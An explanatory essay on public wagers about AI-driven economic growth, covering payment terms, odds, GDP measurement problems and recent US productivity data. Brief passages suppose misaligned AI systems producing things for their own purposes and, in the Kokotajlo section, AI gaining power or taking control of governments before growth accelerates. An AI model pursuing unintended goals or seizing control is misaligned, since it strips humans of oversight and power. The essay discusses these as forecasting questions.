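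In the discussion that followed, Sanders argued that extra brainpower would soon run into other limits. If AI automated half the work of 400 researchers, they could do the work of 800, but the parts that were hard to automate would slow them down. Even if labour were free, they would need chips for their experiments. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objected that the steps were not independent requirements. Better algorithms, for example, would reduce the number of chips needed, so a failure at one step would not necessarily prevent the outcome. Sanders replied that his estimates allowed for links between the steps.

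The 0.4 percent figure isn't Sanders's estimate of his chance of losing to Barnett. He said he would have given a higher probability for a looser definition, such as AI that more than doubled world GDP. World output could also grow by 30 percent in a year while people still did many jobs that AI could not do cheaply.

### Payment in dollars or shares

The loser of each bet will pay whatever shares bought in July 2023 are worth at the time of payment. In the bet with Sanders, the shares are in VOO, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Because 1 July 2023 was a Saturday, the two bettors will presumably use Friday's closing price. Caplan's bet refers to the S&P 500 itself. He explained that he tied the payment to stocks because, if Barnett is right, $2,000 "will be a trivial sum in 2043".

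To see how much the form of payment matters, suppose Barnett and Caplan settle in 2043, when prices are 80 percent higher than in 2023. If there has been a boom, average income and share prices have both risen tenfold after inflation, with income going from $50,000 to $500,000. If there hasn't, income has grown by 2 percent a year and shares have returned 5 percent a year above inflation. The table gives sums in 2023 dollars and compares them with average daily income at the time.

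| Form of payment | Barnett wins $2,000 stake in a boom | Barnett loses $500 stake without a boom | Break-even, counted in days of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dollars | $1,111, or 0.8 days' income | $278, or 1.4 days' income | 63% |
| Dollars adjusted for consumer prices | $2,000, or 1.5 days' income | $500, or 2.5 days' income | 63% |
| Index shares | $20,000, or 15 days' income | $1,327, or 6.5 days' income | 31% |

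The last column assumes that a day's income matters as much to a rich person as to a poor one. On that assumption, Barnett would have to be 63 percent sure of a boom to accept the bet in fixed dollars, but only 31 percent sure to accept it in shares. Adjusting for consumer prices, as the parties to the 2026 bet do, doesn't change the break-even here because inflation reduces the value of both stakes equally. The adjustment preserves the prize's purchasing power, but the prize still becomes small compared with what everyone earns.

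Shares protect Barnett only if the stock market rises with the boom. The profits might go to private companies or to firms outside the United States. If share prices rose threefold while incomes rose tenfold, Barnett's break-even would be about 60 percent, hardly better than with dollars. The published terms also don't mention dividends. A fund that paid out 1.5 percent a year would be worth about a quarter less after 20 years than one that reinvested the money, which would reduce the winnings whichever man won.

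### Why odds are not beliefs

In the example with shares, the bet makes sense for Barnett if he puts the chance of a boom above 31 percent, and for Caplan if he puts it below. The 4 to 1 odds alone would put that dividing line at 20 percent. But Caplan, who wrote that he hoped to lose, would pay when he was rich and collect when he was not, so he could sensibly take the bet even if he thought the chance of a boom was 25 percent.

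*Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 2012) showed that the probabilities people reveal through bets can depend on what else they stand to gain or lose from the event. Someone who owns shares in AI companies might bet against a boom as insurance. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, one bettor describes his wager as a hedge. If the market crashes, he plans to use his winnings to organise communities against the weakened AI companies.

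Large stakes also make people cautious. Suppose someone has $50,000 in savings and values equal percentage changes equally, so that halving the savings hurts as much as doubling them helps. At 4 to 1, they would need a 20.4 percent chance of winning to break even on a $500 stake, barely above the usual 20 percent. On a $25,000 stake, they would need 39 percent. Barnett's stakes were small enough for this to matter little, but betting for show also costs little when stakes are small.

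Caplan has a public betting record, and the damage to his reputation from losing might matter more to him than $2,000. Barnett might value the attention that a bet brings to his argument. So each could rationally accept worse odds, or demand better ones, than his beliefs alone would justify.

The long wait also ties up Caplan's stake for up to 20 years, though he can limit the cost by keeping it in an index fund, where it grows along with what he might owe. Barnett has to trust Caplan to pay, and the risk of default means Barnett needs a higher chance of winning to break even, as does the fast-growth side in the 2026 bet. That risk may be highest in a boom, which could disrupt people's finances and legal systems as well as raise incomes.

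Outside forecasts of the same event vary widely. In November 2025, 43 forecasters gave Caplan an 85 percent chance of winning in Metaculus' *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet* (2024). If they are right, Barnett would lose an average of 25 cents per dollar staked, counted in shares. Traders on Barnett's Manifold question have put the chance of a boom at 45 percent, which would give him an average gain of $1.25 per dollar. They bet play money, so their price is weak evidence that many people would back Barnett with cash.

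An offer to bet can be even harder to interpret than a completed bet. A blogger on the Effective Altruism Forum gave about 60 percent odds to growth of the kind described in MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper and in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research within a few years. The blogger expected GDP to grow by well over 10 percent a year, perhaps over 100 percent. When a critic asked for a cash bet on a near-term prediction, the blogger offered to bet that US GDP would grow by at least 10 percent in at least one of the next 15 years.

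The critic thought the blogger's offer absurdly modest, and wrote that the blogger was either extremely averse to risk, didn't believe the essay, or was leaving out the fine print. But the offer didn't specify odds, and at even money it would be reasonable for someone who saw a 60 percent chance of winning. Someone who offers a bet they feel confident about may also be willing to make a harder one at longer odds.

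But the critic was right to press for a date, because the essay had predicted an intelligence explosion "soon" without giving a year for its 60 percent estimate. When questioned, the blogger put the chance of 10 percent growth by 2029 below 50 percent and said the explosion might be a decade or so away. Readers could learn much more about the blogger's beliefs from that answer than from the offer.

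### Bets that one side cannot collect

If AI killed everyone before 2043, none of Barnett's bets would pay out, so they test the chance of a boom only in futures where people survive to settle them. If Barnett gave a 40 percent chance to a boom, 7 percent to human extinction without one and 53 percent to neither, the relevant probability for the bets would be 40 out of 93, or 43 percent. This adjustment is small for Barnett, but it can make a bet pointless for someone who thinks extinction is likely.

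Christiano ran into this difficulty when he tried to agree on a growth bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for years that AI is likely to destroy humanity. Christiano expected AI to speed up the economy substantially before it became powerful enough to do so. Yudkowsky thought the world might end before the economy sped up that much.

Christiano proposed a bet on four consecutive years of real growth above 10 percent before 2045, and put the chance of this at more than 25 percent. Four such years would make the economy at least 46 percent larger. Both men would have to find the figures plausible and agree that the growth came from automation rather than, say, recovery from a pandemic.

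Yudkowsky would win once the end of the world looked too close for four such years to happen first. Christiano gave the example of growth jumping from below 10 percent one year to 50 percent the next. He admitted that this was unsatisfying, because Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was about to end. A later deadline would raise Christiano's chance of winning and make it even harder for Yudkowsky to collect. Yudkowsky would also win if growth stayed ordinary until 2045, but that would hardly support his view of AI. They did not settle the terms.

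One remedy is to pay the pessimist in advance. *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (Caplan, 2017) describes a bet on whether AI will end the world by the start of 2030. Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky promised to pay back $200, adjusted for consumer prices, if there are still biological humans on the Earth's surface then.

Caplan pays first, so the bet's value to him depends on the interest he could have earned instead. At 2 percent a year above inflation, $100 would grow to $129 over the 13 years. Caplan then breaks even if he has a 65 percent chance of getting his $200, so he can accept a risk of doom of up to 35 percent, assuming Yudkowsky is sure to pay if the world survives. At 5.5 percent, $100 would double without the bet, so even a small risk of doom would make it a bad bet for him. Caplan called it mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5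 percent.

The pessimist has to consider interest too, because if they can borrow cheaply from a bank, they would do better with a loan than with the bet. They also have to use the money before the world ends, so the $100 would do Yudkowsky little good if he put it aside to help cover the repayment.

Greg Colbourn, who also fears that AI will cause human extinction, made a bet in 2024 in which the other side donated €10,000 to PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. Colbourn promised to pay back twice as much, adjusted for inflation, if he or his heirs were alive at the end of 2027. He thought the donation would do more good before the danger arrived than afterwards, and he said openly that he also wanted to show how seriously he took the risk.

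Colbourn later made a smaller bet with Caplan, described in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan 2026). Caplan paid Colbourn $250, and Colbourn will owe him $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to 2030. If Caplan wins, he will double his money in less than four years, a return of more than 19 percent a year above inflation, compared with 5.5 percent on Yudkowsky's terms.

Christiano and Yudkowsky could have adapted this method to growth. Christiano could have paid Yudkowsky $100 at the start, and Yudkowsky could have agreed to pay him $400, adjusted for inflation, if the four years of fast growth occurred. Ignoring interest, Christiano would break even at a 25 percent chance of such growth. Yudkowsky would have the money while he could still use it, and would owe Christiano only if that growth came before the world ended.

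## The Caplan–Karnofsky bet and output that GDP may miss

Caplan also has a bet with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy and the charity evaluator GiveWell. This bet covers both a boom and a collapse, while Caplan's bet with Barnett covers only a boom. Karnofsky suspects that AI will change the world economy dramatically but is undecided whether the change will be good or bad. Caplan expects AI to resemble electricity and the internet, which took decades to have their full effect.

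Caplan published the terms in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in any year through 2044, real GWP is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise, Caplan wins $1,000. Both sums rise with consumer prices. Karnofsky breaks even if his chance of winning is 1 in 6, or about 17 percent.

The bet's terms refer to world output "conceptually, as opposed to officially", so official statistics don't settle it. Caplan himself decides whether output has plausibly crossed either threshold.

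### A level instead of a growth rate

World output has to grow by an average of 7.2 percent a year to quadruple in 20 years. At the usual 3 percent, it would reach only 1.8 times its 2024 level. Because the test is how large the economy becomes, Karnofsky can lose while Barnett wins his bets on a single year of 30 percent growth, or win while Barnett loses.

| Growth of world output from 2024 | Size in 2044, compared with 2024 | Karnofsky | Barnett |
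|---|---|---|---|
| 3% every year | 1.8 times | loses | loses |
| 8% every year | 4.7 times | wins | loses |
| 3% a year, except for one year of 30% before 2043 | 2.3 times | loses | wins |
| 3% a year until 2039, then 21% a year | 4.0 times | wins | loses |

Growth that lasts counts for more in the level test, but a late start makes the test much harder to pass. If growth stays at 3 percent until 2034, it has to average 11.5 percent over the following ten years.

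The bet needs no rule about previous peaks, because recovery from a recession cannot by itself take output to four times its 2024 level. But measuring from a fixed starting point can also miss large changes. If output tripled by 2035 and then fell by two thirds, it would be back at its 2024 level and Karnofsky would lose.

### Feast, famine and a judge with a stake

Karnofsky wanted a bet on things getting "extremely crazy", whether through a productivity explosion or a catastrophe. He believes his side would have lost in every earlier 20-year period in history. A halving of world output would be extraordinary, since the IMF figures for 2021 imply that it fell by only about 3 percent in 2020, the first year of Covid.

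Because the bet covers both directions, Karnofsky can add the two probabilities. If he gives a fourfold rise a 12 percent chance and a fall by half a 6 percent chance, his total is 18 percent, just enough to justify the bet. As in the 2026 bet on US growth, AI doesn't have to be the cause, so Karnofsky would also win if a nuclear war halved world output.

But he might have trouble collecting after a catastrophe. If either man dies or becomes incapacitated before the bet is resolved, neither side pays, although a backup judge will still name a winner. In a disaster that killed half of humanity at random, the chance of both men surviving would be about one in four. Caplan's end-of-the-world bets avoid this problem by paying the pessimist in advance.

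Caplan acknowledges that the terms make him the judge in his own case and writes that he is humbled by Karnofsky's trust. Once the two men had decided to look beyond official figures, someone had to judge what those figures missed. The word "plausible" gives Karnofsky some protection, because Caplan should concede even if he thinks output probably fell a little short. If output stopped at 3.99 times its 2024 level, as one reader joked it might, Karnofsky should win if there were any reasonable doubt about the data.

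### How GDP treats a product whose price collapses

Suppose an economy produces only translations and haircuts. In year 1, people buy 20 translations at $1 each and four haircuts at $20 each. AI then doubles the number of translations every year and cuts their price by three quarters, while haircuts stay the same.

| Year | Translations | Price of each | Spending on translations | Growth at year 1 prices | Chained growth |
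|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | $1.00 | $20.00 | | |
| 2 | 40 | 25 cents | $10.00 | 20% | 12.7% |
| 3 | 80 | 6.3 cents | $5.00 | 33% | 7.0% |
| 4 | 160 | 1.6 cents | $2.50 | 50% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 320 | 0.4 cents | $1.25 | 67% | 1.9% |

The last column uses the official US method, which BEA's *Estimating Methods* (2023) illustrates with an example of apples and oranges. Statisticians value both years' output at the earlier year's prices and then at the later year's prices. Output rises from $100 to $120 at year 1 prices, a factor of 1.2, and from $85 to $90 at year 2 prices, a factor of 1.059. The official figure is the geometric mean of the two factors, √(1.2 × 1.059) = 1.127, or growth of 12.7 percent. Statisticians then chain the years together by multiplying these annual means.

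By year 5, output has quadrupled at year 1 prices but risen only 27 percent on the chained measure. The terms of Karnofsky's bet don't specify which kind of "real" output has to quadruple, so in an economy like this one Caplan could defend either answer.

The United States measured real GDP at fixed prices until 1996, and the growth rate depended heavily on which year's prices were used. Whelan (2000), in *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*, calculated that the US economy grew by 4.5 percent in 1998 at 1995 prices but by 37.4 percent at 1970 prices. Computers were extremely expensive in 1970, so at that year's prices each one sold in 1998 counted as a huge amount of output. An ordinary year can therefore pass a test for explosive growth if the prices used are old enough.

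A falling price reduces a product's contribution to GDP growth only if people spend a shrinking share of their money on it. If the price of translations only halved each year, people would keep spending $20 on them, and chained growth would be 15.5 percent every year. *Using Chain-Weighted NIPA Data* (Jones 2002) gives a similar example in which people always spend half their income on computers and half on oranges. Computer output grows by 10 percent a year, orange output stays the same, and GDP grows by a steady 5 percent.

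### New, better and free products

Chaining assumes that statisticians know how much each price has changed, but that is hard to know when the product changes too. If this year's laptop costs the same as last year's but is better, its price has in effect fallen. Statisticians sometimes estimate the fall from the prices buyers pay for features such as memory, which is called hedonic adjustment. Price changes are harder to estimate for new products because they have no earlier price. Korinek and Patrick McKelvey cite an estimate that the official index of US telephone prices rose 2.3 percentage points a year too fast because it left out mobile phones. But if telephone services were 3 percent of spending, correcting the error would add less than 0.1 percentage points to total growth.

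AI is improving much faster than telephones did. In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) tracked the cheapest AI model at each level of benchmark performance and found that the price per token, roughly a word fragment, fell by about 97 percent a year. Because models were giving longer answers, they estimated that the effective price fell by 94 percent a year. Statistical agencies rarely record price falls of more than 20 or 30 percent a year, even for fast-moving technologies such as computer chips.

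With this adjustment and a similar one for training, US AI output grew by more than 2,000 percent in both 2024 and 2025, while spending on AI computing grew by a little over 140 percent. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that a better benchmark score may not be worth proportionally more to anyone. And most AI output is an intermediate good, something firms use up in making other products. GDP counts only final products, so a bakery that used a thousand times more AI would raise GDP only if it sold more or better bread, or made it with less of something else.

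Consumers also use chatbots that cost them little or nothing. Economists estimate the value of such services by asking how much people would have to receive to give them up. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the benefit to US consumers, beyond what they pay, at $116 billion a year in July 2025 and $183 billion in July 2026. If GDP had included that $67 billion increase, US growth over the year would have been about 0.2 percentage points higher. A small number of enthusiasts account for much of the value. In March 2026, the average user wanted $124.50 to give up AI chatbots for a month, but the median was only $11.40, according to the working paper *What is Generative AI Worth?*

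Estimates for earlier products are of a similar size. *GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2023) estimates that counting the benefits of Facebook would add 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points to annual growth in economic welfare, and that counting smartphone improvements would add about 0.63 points.

Official figures can also miss what firms spend on preparing to use AI. National accounts count a new factory as investment, but Sytsma (2025) notes in *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth* that they often treat the cost of redesigning a business and retraining its staff as an everyday expense. Measured productivity can therefore stagnate while firms reorganise, then pick up once the changes raise output.

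None of these estimates comes close to raising growth from 3 percent to the 7.2 percent Karnofsky needs. But they describe economies in which people still do most of the work. Korinek and McKelvey think the errors could become much larger if AI output no longer depends on human labour.

### Output that AI systems make for each other

Korinek had raised a more radical possibility in *Comments on GWP Growth*, his review of a draft of Davidson's report on explosive growth. He imagined two islands that trade with each other. Humans live on one and sell oil, while AIs live on the other and sell services. The AIs' technology doubles every year, but their services are only a small part of what humans buy, and the humans' own energy becomes more expensive. Human GDP therefore rises modestly while AI GDP almost doubles every year.

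To illustrate how wide the gap could be, suppose humans always spend 5 percent of their income on AI services, and the quantity they buy doubles every year while everything else they buy grows by 2 percent. Chained human GDP then grows by about 5.7 percent a year and triples in 20 years. Karnofsky would lose if only human GDP counted, even though the AI economy had become about a million times as large.

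Korinek said one of his central scenarios was an AI take-off alongside a relatively stagnant human economy. GDP may miss part of such a take-off because it counts only final products, which are either things people consume or lasting investments such as server farms. Most of the electricity and maintenance that AI systems use counts as an intermediate good. An AI economy that built many new data centres would therefore raise official GDP more than one that mainly ran existing ones.

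In their 2026 paper, Korinek and McKelvey began to measure AI GDP. They treat the AI economy almost as a foreign country that imports electricity and computing equipment from humans and sells them answers. They count training a new model as investment. By this measure, US AI GDP grew by more than 2,500 percent in both 2024 and 2025, so anyone who had bet on explosive growth in AI GDP would already have won. Winning that bet wouldn't have settled any of the disagreements about how much the human economy will grow.

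Karnofsky's terms also cover AI systems that produce things for their own purposes. He had in mind misaligned AIs (AIs with goals their makers did not intend) that might build huge amounts in outer space without enriching or attacking humans. Caplan has agreed to count this production, even though official statistics might ignore it because it would belong to no country and no human would buy or sell it.

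But he would have no prices to value it with. If AIs built a billion machines on the Moon that no human wanted, he could value them at what similar machines cost on Earth, at the cost of their energy, or at almost nothing. One method might put world output well above four times its 2024 level, while another might barely change it.

Counting AI production could even make Karnofsky lose the bet. Suppose the human economy shrank to 40 percent of its 2024 size while AIs produced as much for themselves as the whole world had produced in 2024. Human output alone would meet the famine condition, but the combined total would be 1.4 times the 2024 level and meet neither condition. Caplan could still concede on the grounds that the terms can plausibly be read to cover a collapse of human output, but they don't require him to.

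### Kokotajlo on why GDP may react too late

Even perfectly measured GDP might reveal AI's most important effects too late. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (December 2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued that people worried about AI should care most about the "point of no return", when humanity loses most of its ability to reduce the danger. He thought there was a good chance that this would happen before world economic growth sped up.

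He argues that growth and loss of control would both result from advances in AI, but could require different abilities and take different amounts of time. To speed up the whole economy, AI has to be cheaper than human workers in many jobs, and firms have to design products and build factories. An AI that cost a million dollars a day to run would be too expensive for most jobs but might still help a political faction gain power. Governments might also keep their best AI secret during a cold war, in which case it would have little effect on the economy.

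Kokotajlo's main historical example was European colonial expansion. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, but growth in world output didn't really pick up until around 1850. Someone watching only GWP would have missed one of history's largest shifts of power. Kokotajlo warned against relying heavily on the analogy. It shows only that power can shift before growth accelerates, not that AI is likely to follow the same order.

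He also considered the objection that AI has many more ways to be useful than to cause a disaster, so some extra growth should come first. He replied that AI might have to automate perhaps 30 percent of human tasks before growth sped up noticeably, and by then it might also have the skills to bring about a point of no return. The danger could therefore come first, depending on which tasks AI learns early and how quickly firms adopt it.

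The argument matters more for Karnofsky's bet than for Moll's. Moll and MacAskill disagree about growth, so growth is a reasonable test. Karnofsky wanted to capture many kinds of upheaval, but Caplan would win if AI took control of governments in 2043 while output grew at its usual rate. A test based on one leading country might give an earlier signal. In a reply to a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of his essay, Kokotajlo agreed that the GDP of the most advanced countries was a better measure than GWP, because growth would probably speed up there first.

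### Trammell's string quartets

The word "conceptually" implies that world output has a true value, which official statistics measure imperfectly. Trammell (2026) argues in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* that no such value exists. Better surveys could fix many of the problems with measuring free services and new products, but he thinks a deeper problem would remain.

In his example, an economy produces only food, and its output grows by 5 percent a year. Then someone invents string quartets, whose output soon grows by only 1 percent a year. As people get all the food they want, they spend a growing share of their money on music. GDP growth gradually falls from 5 percent towards 1 percent, even though people have just as much food as before and now have music too.

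If the quartets later disappeared, people would have the same food as if no one had invented them, but real GDP would be lower, because chaining would have recorded years of slower growth and then a loss. Real GDP depends on the path an economy takes as well as on what it ends up producing. So even with perfect data, Caplan could not always determine how many times larger the 2044 economy was than the 2024 one.

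Chained GDP avoids this problem if everyone has the same tastes and richer people buy the same things as poorer people in the same proportions, but real people don't behave like this. In Epoch AI's interview, Trammell imagined an economy whose only product was horses. Doubling the number of horses would always double GDP. But more horses would make people better off only up to a point, and perhaps no number of them would be as good as what a middle-class American can buy today.

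Trammell accepts that GDP is useful for comparing countries in the same year, or the same country over time. He criticizes its use for comparing possible futures. One future might have faster GDP growth because it produced ever more of today's goods, while another had slower growth but many valuable new goods.

Trammell doesn't conclude that explosive GDP growth is unlikely. If robots could do everything, including build more robots, he thinks growth could become millions of times faster than today, though new goods might also hold it down. He gives a 1 in 3 chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural resources or human contact, will permanently limit GDP before growth has risen more than tenfold. Including other slow outcomes, he sees about a 1 in 2 chance that growth never exceeds ten times its current rate. Ten times the world's current growth rate is roughly Davidson's 30 percent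 threshold, but Trammell's estimate has no deadline, so it isn't a forecast for 2044.

Instead of GDP, Trammell suggests using energy use to measure how quickly civilisation is using up resources, and a combination of interest rates and the value people place on their lives to measure how well off they are. He tentatively grants that GDP growth might be a reasonable guide to how fast the world seems to be changing. If that is right, GDP suits Karnofsky's purpose better than the rest of Trammell's argument suggests, because Karnofsky wanted to bet on things getting "extremely crazy".

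### Why bettors still use GDP

Kokotajlo anticipated the reply that GWP is at least concrete and easy to measure, and answered that an imprecise definition of what matters is better than a precise definition of something else. That is a reasonable rule for research, where people can refine a definition as they learn more. But two people betting money need a number that neither of them controls, because they have reasons to interpret an imprecise definition differently.

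The *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* uses official GDP figures from the BEA, which, unlike Caplan, has no stake in the outcome. The bettors can also allow for the flaws in GDP when they choose their odds. Someone who expects AI to transform the world but doesn't expect official GDP to reflect it should bet on Moll's side.

Suppose Karnofsky saw a 25 percent chance of a change large enough to win his bet, but thought official figures would show only 60 percent of such changes. His chance of winning on official data would be 15 percent, below the 1 in 6 he needs. The "conceptually" clause could raise it to 25 percent, but only if Caplan always agreed with him about what the figures had missed. If Caplan conceded half of the cases the figures missed, Karnofsky's chance would be 20 percent. That would still justify the bet, but the result would depend on Caplan's judgement as well as on the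 economy.

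## Bets on near-term US productivity and a normal economy

Two other bets depend mostly on official US statistics and end before 2030, years earlier than the bets on explosive growth. In one, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Robert Gordon disagree about how fast US productivity will grow in the 2020s. In the other, which seems to have been offered but never accepted, the writer Freddie deBoer predicted that the US economy would still look normal in 2029.

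### Brynjolfsson's bet with Gordon

Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, wins the bet if labour productivity in private US nonfarm businesses grows by more than 1.8 percent a year on average from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. Otherwise Gordon, a professor at Northwestern University, wins. They registered it on Long Bets, a website for public predictions. The stakes are only $400, and Brynjolfsson called the wager "more of a reputational bet" in Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom*.

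When Gordon and Brynjolfsson made the bet, the target of 1.8 percent annual productivity growth looked demanding. According to *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, an essay by one of Brynjolfsson's business partners, Gordon pointed out that productivity had grown by only 1.1 percent a year in the 2010s. More recent estimates for that decade are nearer 1.5 percent, which makes the target less ambitious than it seemed.

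Brynjolfsson expects AI to help almost every industry and to speed up research, but only after a delay, because measured productivity can stagnate while firms reorganise. He calls this slow and then fast growth a J-curve. Electricity took about 30 years to deliver its full benefits, but he thinks AI will take much less time because people can use it without special hardware or skills. In his research, customer service agents became as much as 34 percent more productive when they started using a language model.

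Gordon also expects AI to raise productivity, but not as much as electricity or computers did. He told Marketplace that growth had stayed modest for 20 years despite smartphones and apps, which he considers minor compared with the switch from horses to trucks. He doubts that AI can automate enough tasks to make much difference nationally. Even a large gain in one job can have little effect on the total. If customer service made up 2 percent of the economy, a 34 percent gain there would give national productivity a one-time increase of about 0.7 percent.

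So far, Brynjolfsson is comfortably ahead. Productivity grew by 2.2 percent a year from the end of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) figures in The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Output per hour is now about 15.8 percent higher than at the end of 2019. To match ten years of growth at 1.8 percent, which would make it 19.5 percent higher, it has to rise another 3.2 percent in the remaining three and a quarter years, or about 1.0 percent a year.

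Gordon wins only if growth is no faster than that. Brynjolfsson would win even if productivity growth fell back to the 1.1 percent that Gordon gave for the 2010s.

This calculation starts from the end of 2019, so it includes growth during the first quarter of 2020. Someone could also read the bet as starting from that quarter's productivity level, which would change the result slightly.

Revisions to the data are a bigger source of uncertainty. In March 2026, the running average rose from 2.0 to 2.2 percent, partly because the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimates of hours worked in 2024 and 2025 (*Productivity and Costs*, 2026). If later revisions took the average back to 2.0 percent, Brynjolfsson would need growth of about 1.4 percent a year to win, instead of 1.0 percent.

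### The US economy in late 2026

The nonfarm business sector, which excludes farms, government, nonprofit institutions and households, produces about three quarters of US GDP. The table gives its growth in percent, using Bureau of Labor Statistics figures from March 2026.

| Year | Output | Hours worked | Output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 7.6 | 5.4 | 2.1 |
| 2022 | 2.5 | 4.0 | −1.5 |
| 2023 | 3.1 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
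| 2024 | 2.9 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| 2025 | 2.6 | 0.4 | 2.2 |

Productivity then rose by 2.1 percent between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. These rates are clearly higher than those of the 2010s, but they are not unusual, since US productivity has grown by an average of 2.2 percent a year since 1947.

Single quarters are much more erratic. Quartz (2026) reported in June that the BLS had cut its estimate of first-quarter productivity growth from 0.8 to 0.3 percent, with business output growing by 1.0 percent. In the third quarter, productivity grew by 3.6 percent and output by 3.7 percent. These are annual rates, so output grew by only about 0.9 percent during the third quarter itself. To win the 2026 bet against Moll, MacAskill needs output per head to grow about four times as fast as that for a whole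 year.

The share of business output that goes to workers fell to 53.0 percent in the third quarter, the lowest since records began in 1947. Economists would expect the share to fall if machines were replacing workers, but it can also fall because companies are making higher profits for other reasons.

### How much AI has contributed

What firms spend on building AI is easier to measure than the work AI does once they use it. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026), who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, used the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to estimate the effect of this spending. He compared the actual economy with one in which spending on data centres, computers and communication equipment had stayed on its 2015–2022 trend.

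By the third quarter of 2026, the extra spending had reached 1.3 percent of GDP but had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent. Furman assumed that three quarters of the spending went to imports, mainly computers and communication equipment. GDP counts only what a country produces, so statisticians add an imported server to investment and subtract it as an import. The extra demand also raises interest rates in the model, which discourages other investment, such as housebuilding.

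The boom in AI shares has made shareholders richer, and their spending has raised GDP further. Furman estimated that the combined effect has raised the level of GDP by about 0.6 percent since mid-2024, when the extra spending began. That is less than 0.3 percentage points of growth a year. EconoTimes reported a far higher figure for AI-related capital spending, 1.39 points, possibly because that figure doesn't subtract imports.

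A data-centre boom on this pattern would not be enough for MacAskill to win his bet. Even if the extra spending kept growing by half a percent of GDP a year, it would raise GDP by only about 0.7 percent by the end of 2028. The effect would be larger if American factories made the equipment, but Furman notes that the economy is already close to full employment, which means many of the workers would have to leave other jobs.

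Furman's estimate leaves out any productivity gains from using AI. He thinks small gains have begun, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". Chad Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago, is similarly cautious in *Understanding AI and Productivity* (2026), published by the Economic Innovation Group. He finds that productivity growth rose from about 1.5 percent a year in the 2010s to about 2.2 percent from mid-2022. If the faster rate lasted for a decade, GDP per capita would be about 7 percent higher than at the old rate.

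AI alone is unlikely to have started this acceleration, because ChatGPT came out only in November 2022, when investment in AI was still small. Another possible cause, according to Syverson, is that Americans had begun changing jobs and starting businesses more often during the pandemic. AI could still be contributing now, and he thinks this becomes more plausible as the faster growth continues.

If AI were responsible, productivity growth should have sped up most in the industries that use it most. Syverson found that it had, but the relationship was weak enough to be due to chance. The relationship was more than twice as strong without retail, where productivity accelerated sharply although few retailers had adopted AI. Syverson admits that dropping an awkward case like this means "treading on thin statistical ice".

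Output per worker in the US information sector grew by 13.7 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.17 percent for the whole economy, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). The sector includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data centres. But its output per worker had already been growing by an average of 7.7 percent a year since 2010, so only about six points of the latest growth are unusual.

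The sector employs 1.8 percent of workers. According to St. Louis Fed figures, each of them produced about four times as much as the average worker in early 2024, which makes the sector about 7 percent of output. Six extra percentage points of growth there would add roughly 0.4 points to national growth. That would be substantial, but it may not all come from people working better with AI. Data centres produce a lot with few employees, so building more of them raises the sector's output per worker even if everyone else there works as before.

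Brynjolfsson reads the recent data more confidently, writing in the Financial Times in early 2026 that the United States was moving from an investment phase to a "harvest phase". The economist Daniel Rock, who developed the J-curve idea with Brynjolfsson and Syverson, expects him to win. But he thinks the productivity figures probably reflect machine learning from the 2010s, and that generative AI is still too new to show up in them. Brynjolfsson could therefore be right about AI's effect on productivity even if chatbots had contributed almost nothing.

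The J-curve also makes fast productivity growth harder to interpret. Statisticians don't count better organisation as an input, so once it helps firms produce more, measured productivity grows faster than true productivity. Syverson says the earlier phase, when the figures understate growth, can last well over a decade. Slow growth now therefore wouldn't show that AI had failed, and fast growth in 2029 might partly reflect work that firms did years earlier.

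AI may explain part of the 0.7-point acceleration since the 2010s, but nobody can yet say how much. Even if AI explained all of it, the effect would be far smaller than the 13-point rise MacAskill needs.

### DeBoer's 17 conditions

In February 2026, DeBoer offered to bet Scott Alexander, a blogger and co-author of *AI 2027*, $5,000 that AI would not meaningfully disrupt the economy within three years (quoted in *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off*). He explained that he chose economic indicators because people can measure them, while they can argue endlessly about whether a machine has reached AGI (quoted in Kling's *AI and the Economy*).

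Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* reproduces deBoer's 17 conditions, all of which must be true on 14 February 2029 for him to win.

| Area | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Labour market | Unemployment is at most 18%; at least 68% of people aged 25–54 are in the labour force; no BLS occupational category has lost half its jobs |
| Growth | Real GDP is between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level; productivity growth has not exceeded 8% in any year or 20% over three years |
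| Prices and shares | The S&P 500 is between 60% below and 225% above its February 2026 level; inflation has averaged between −2% and 18% a year |
| Companies | The median Fortune 500 profit margin is 2–35%; the five largest companies make up at most 65% of the S&P 500's value |
| Office and professional work | Employment in professional and business services is down by at most 35%; combined employment of software developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers is down by at most 45%; the median real wage in computer and mathematical jobs is down by at most 60%; graduates earn at least 30% more than people with only a high school education |
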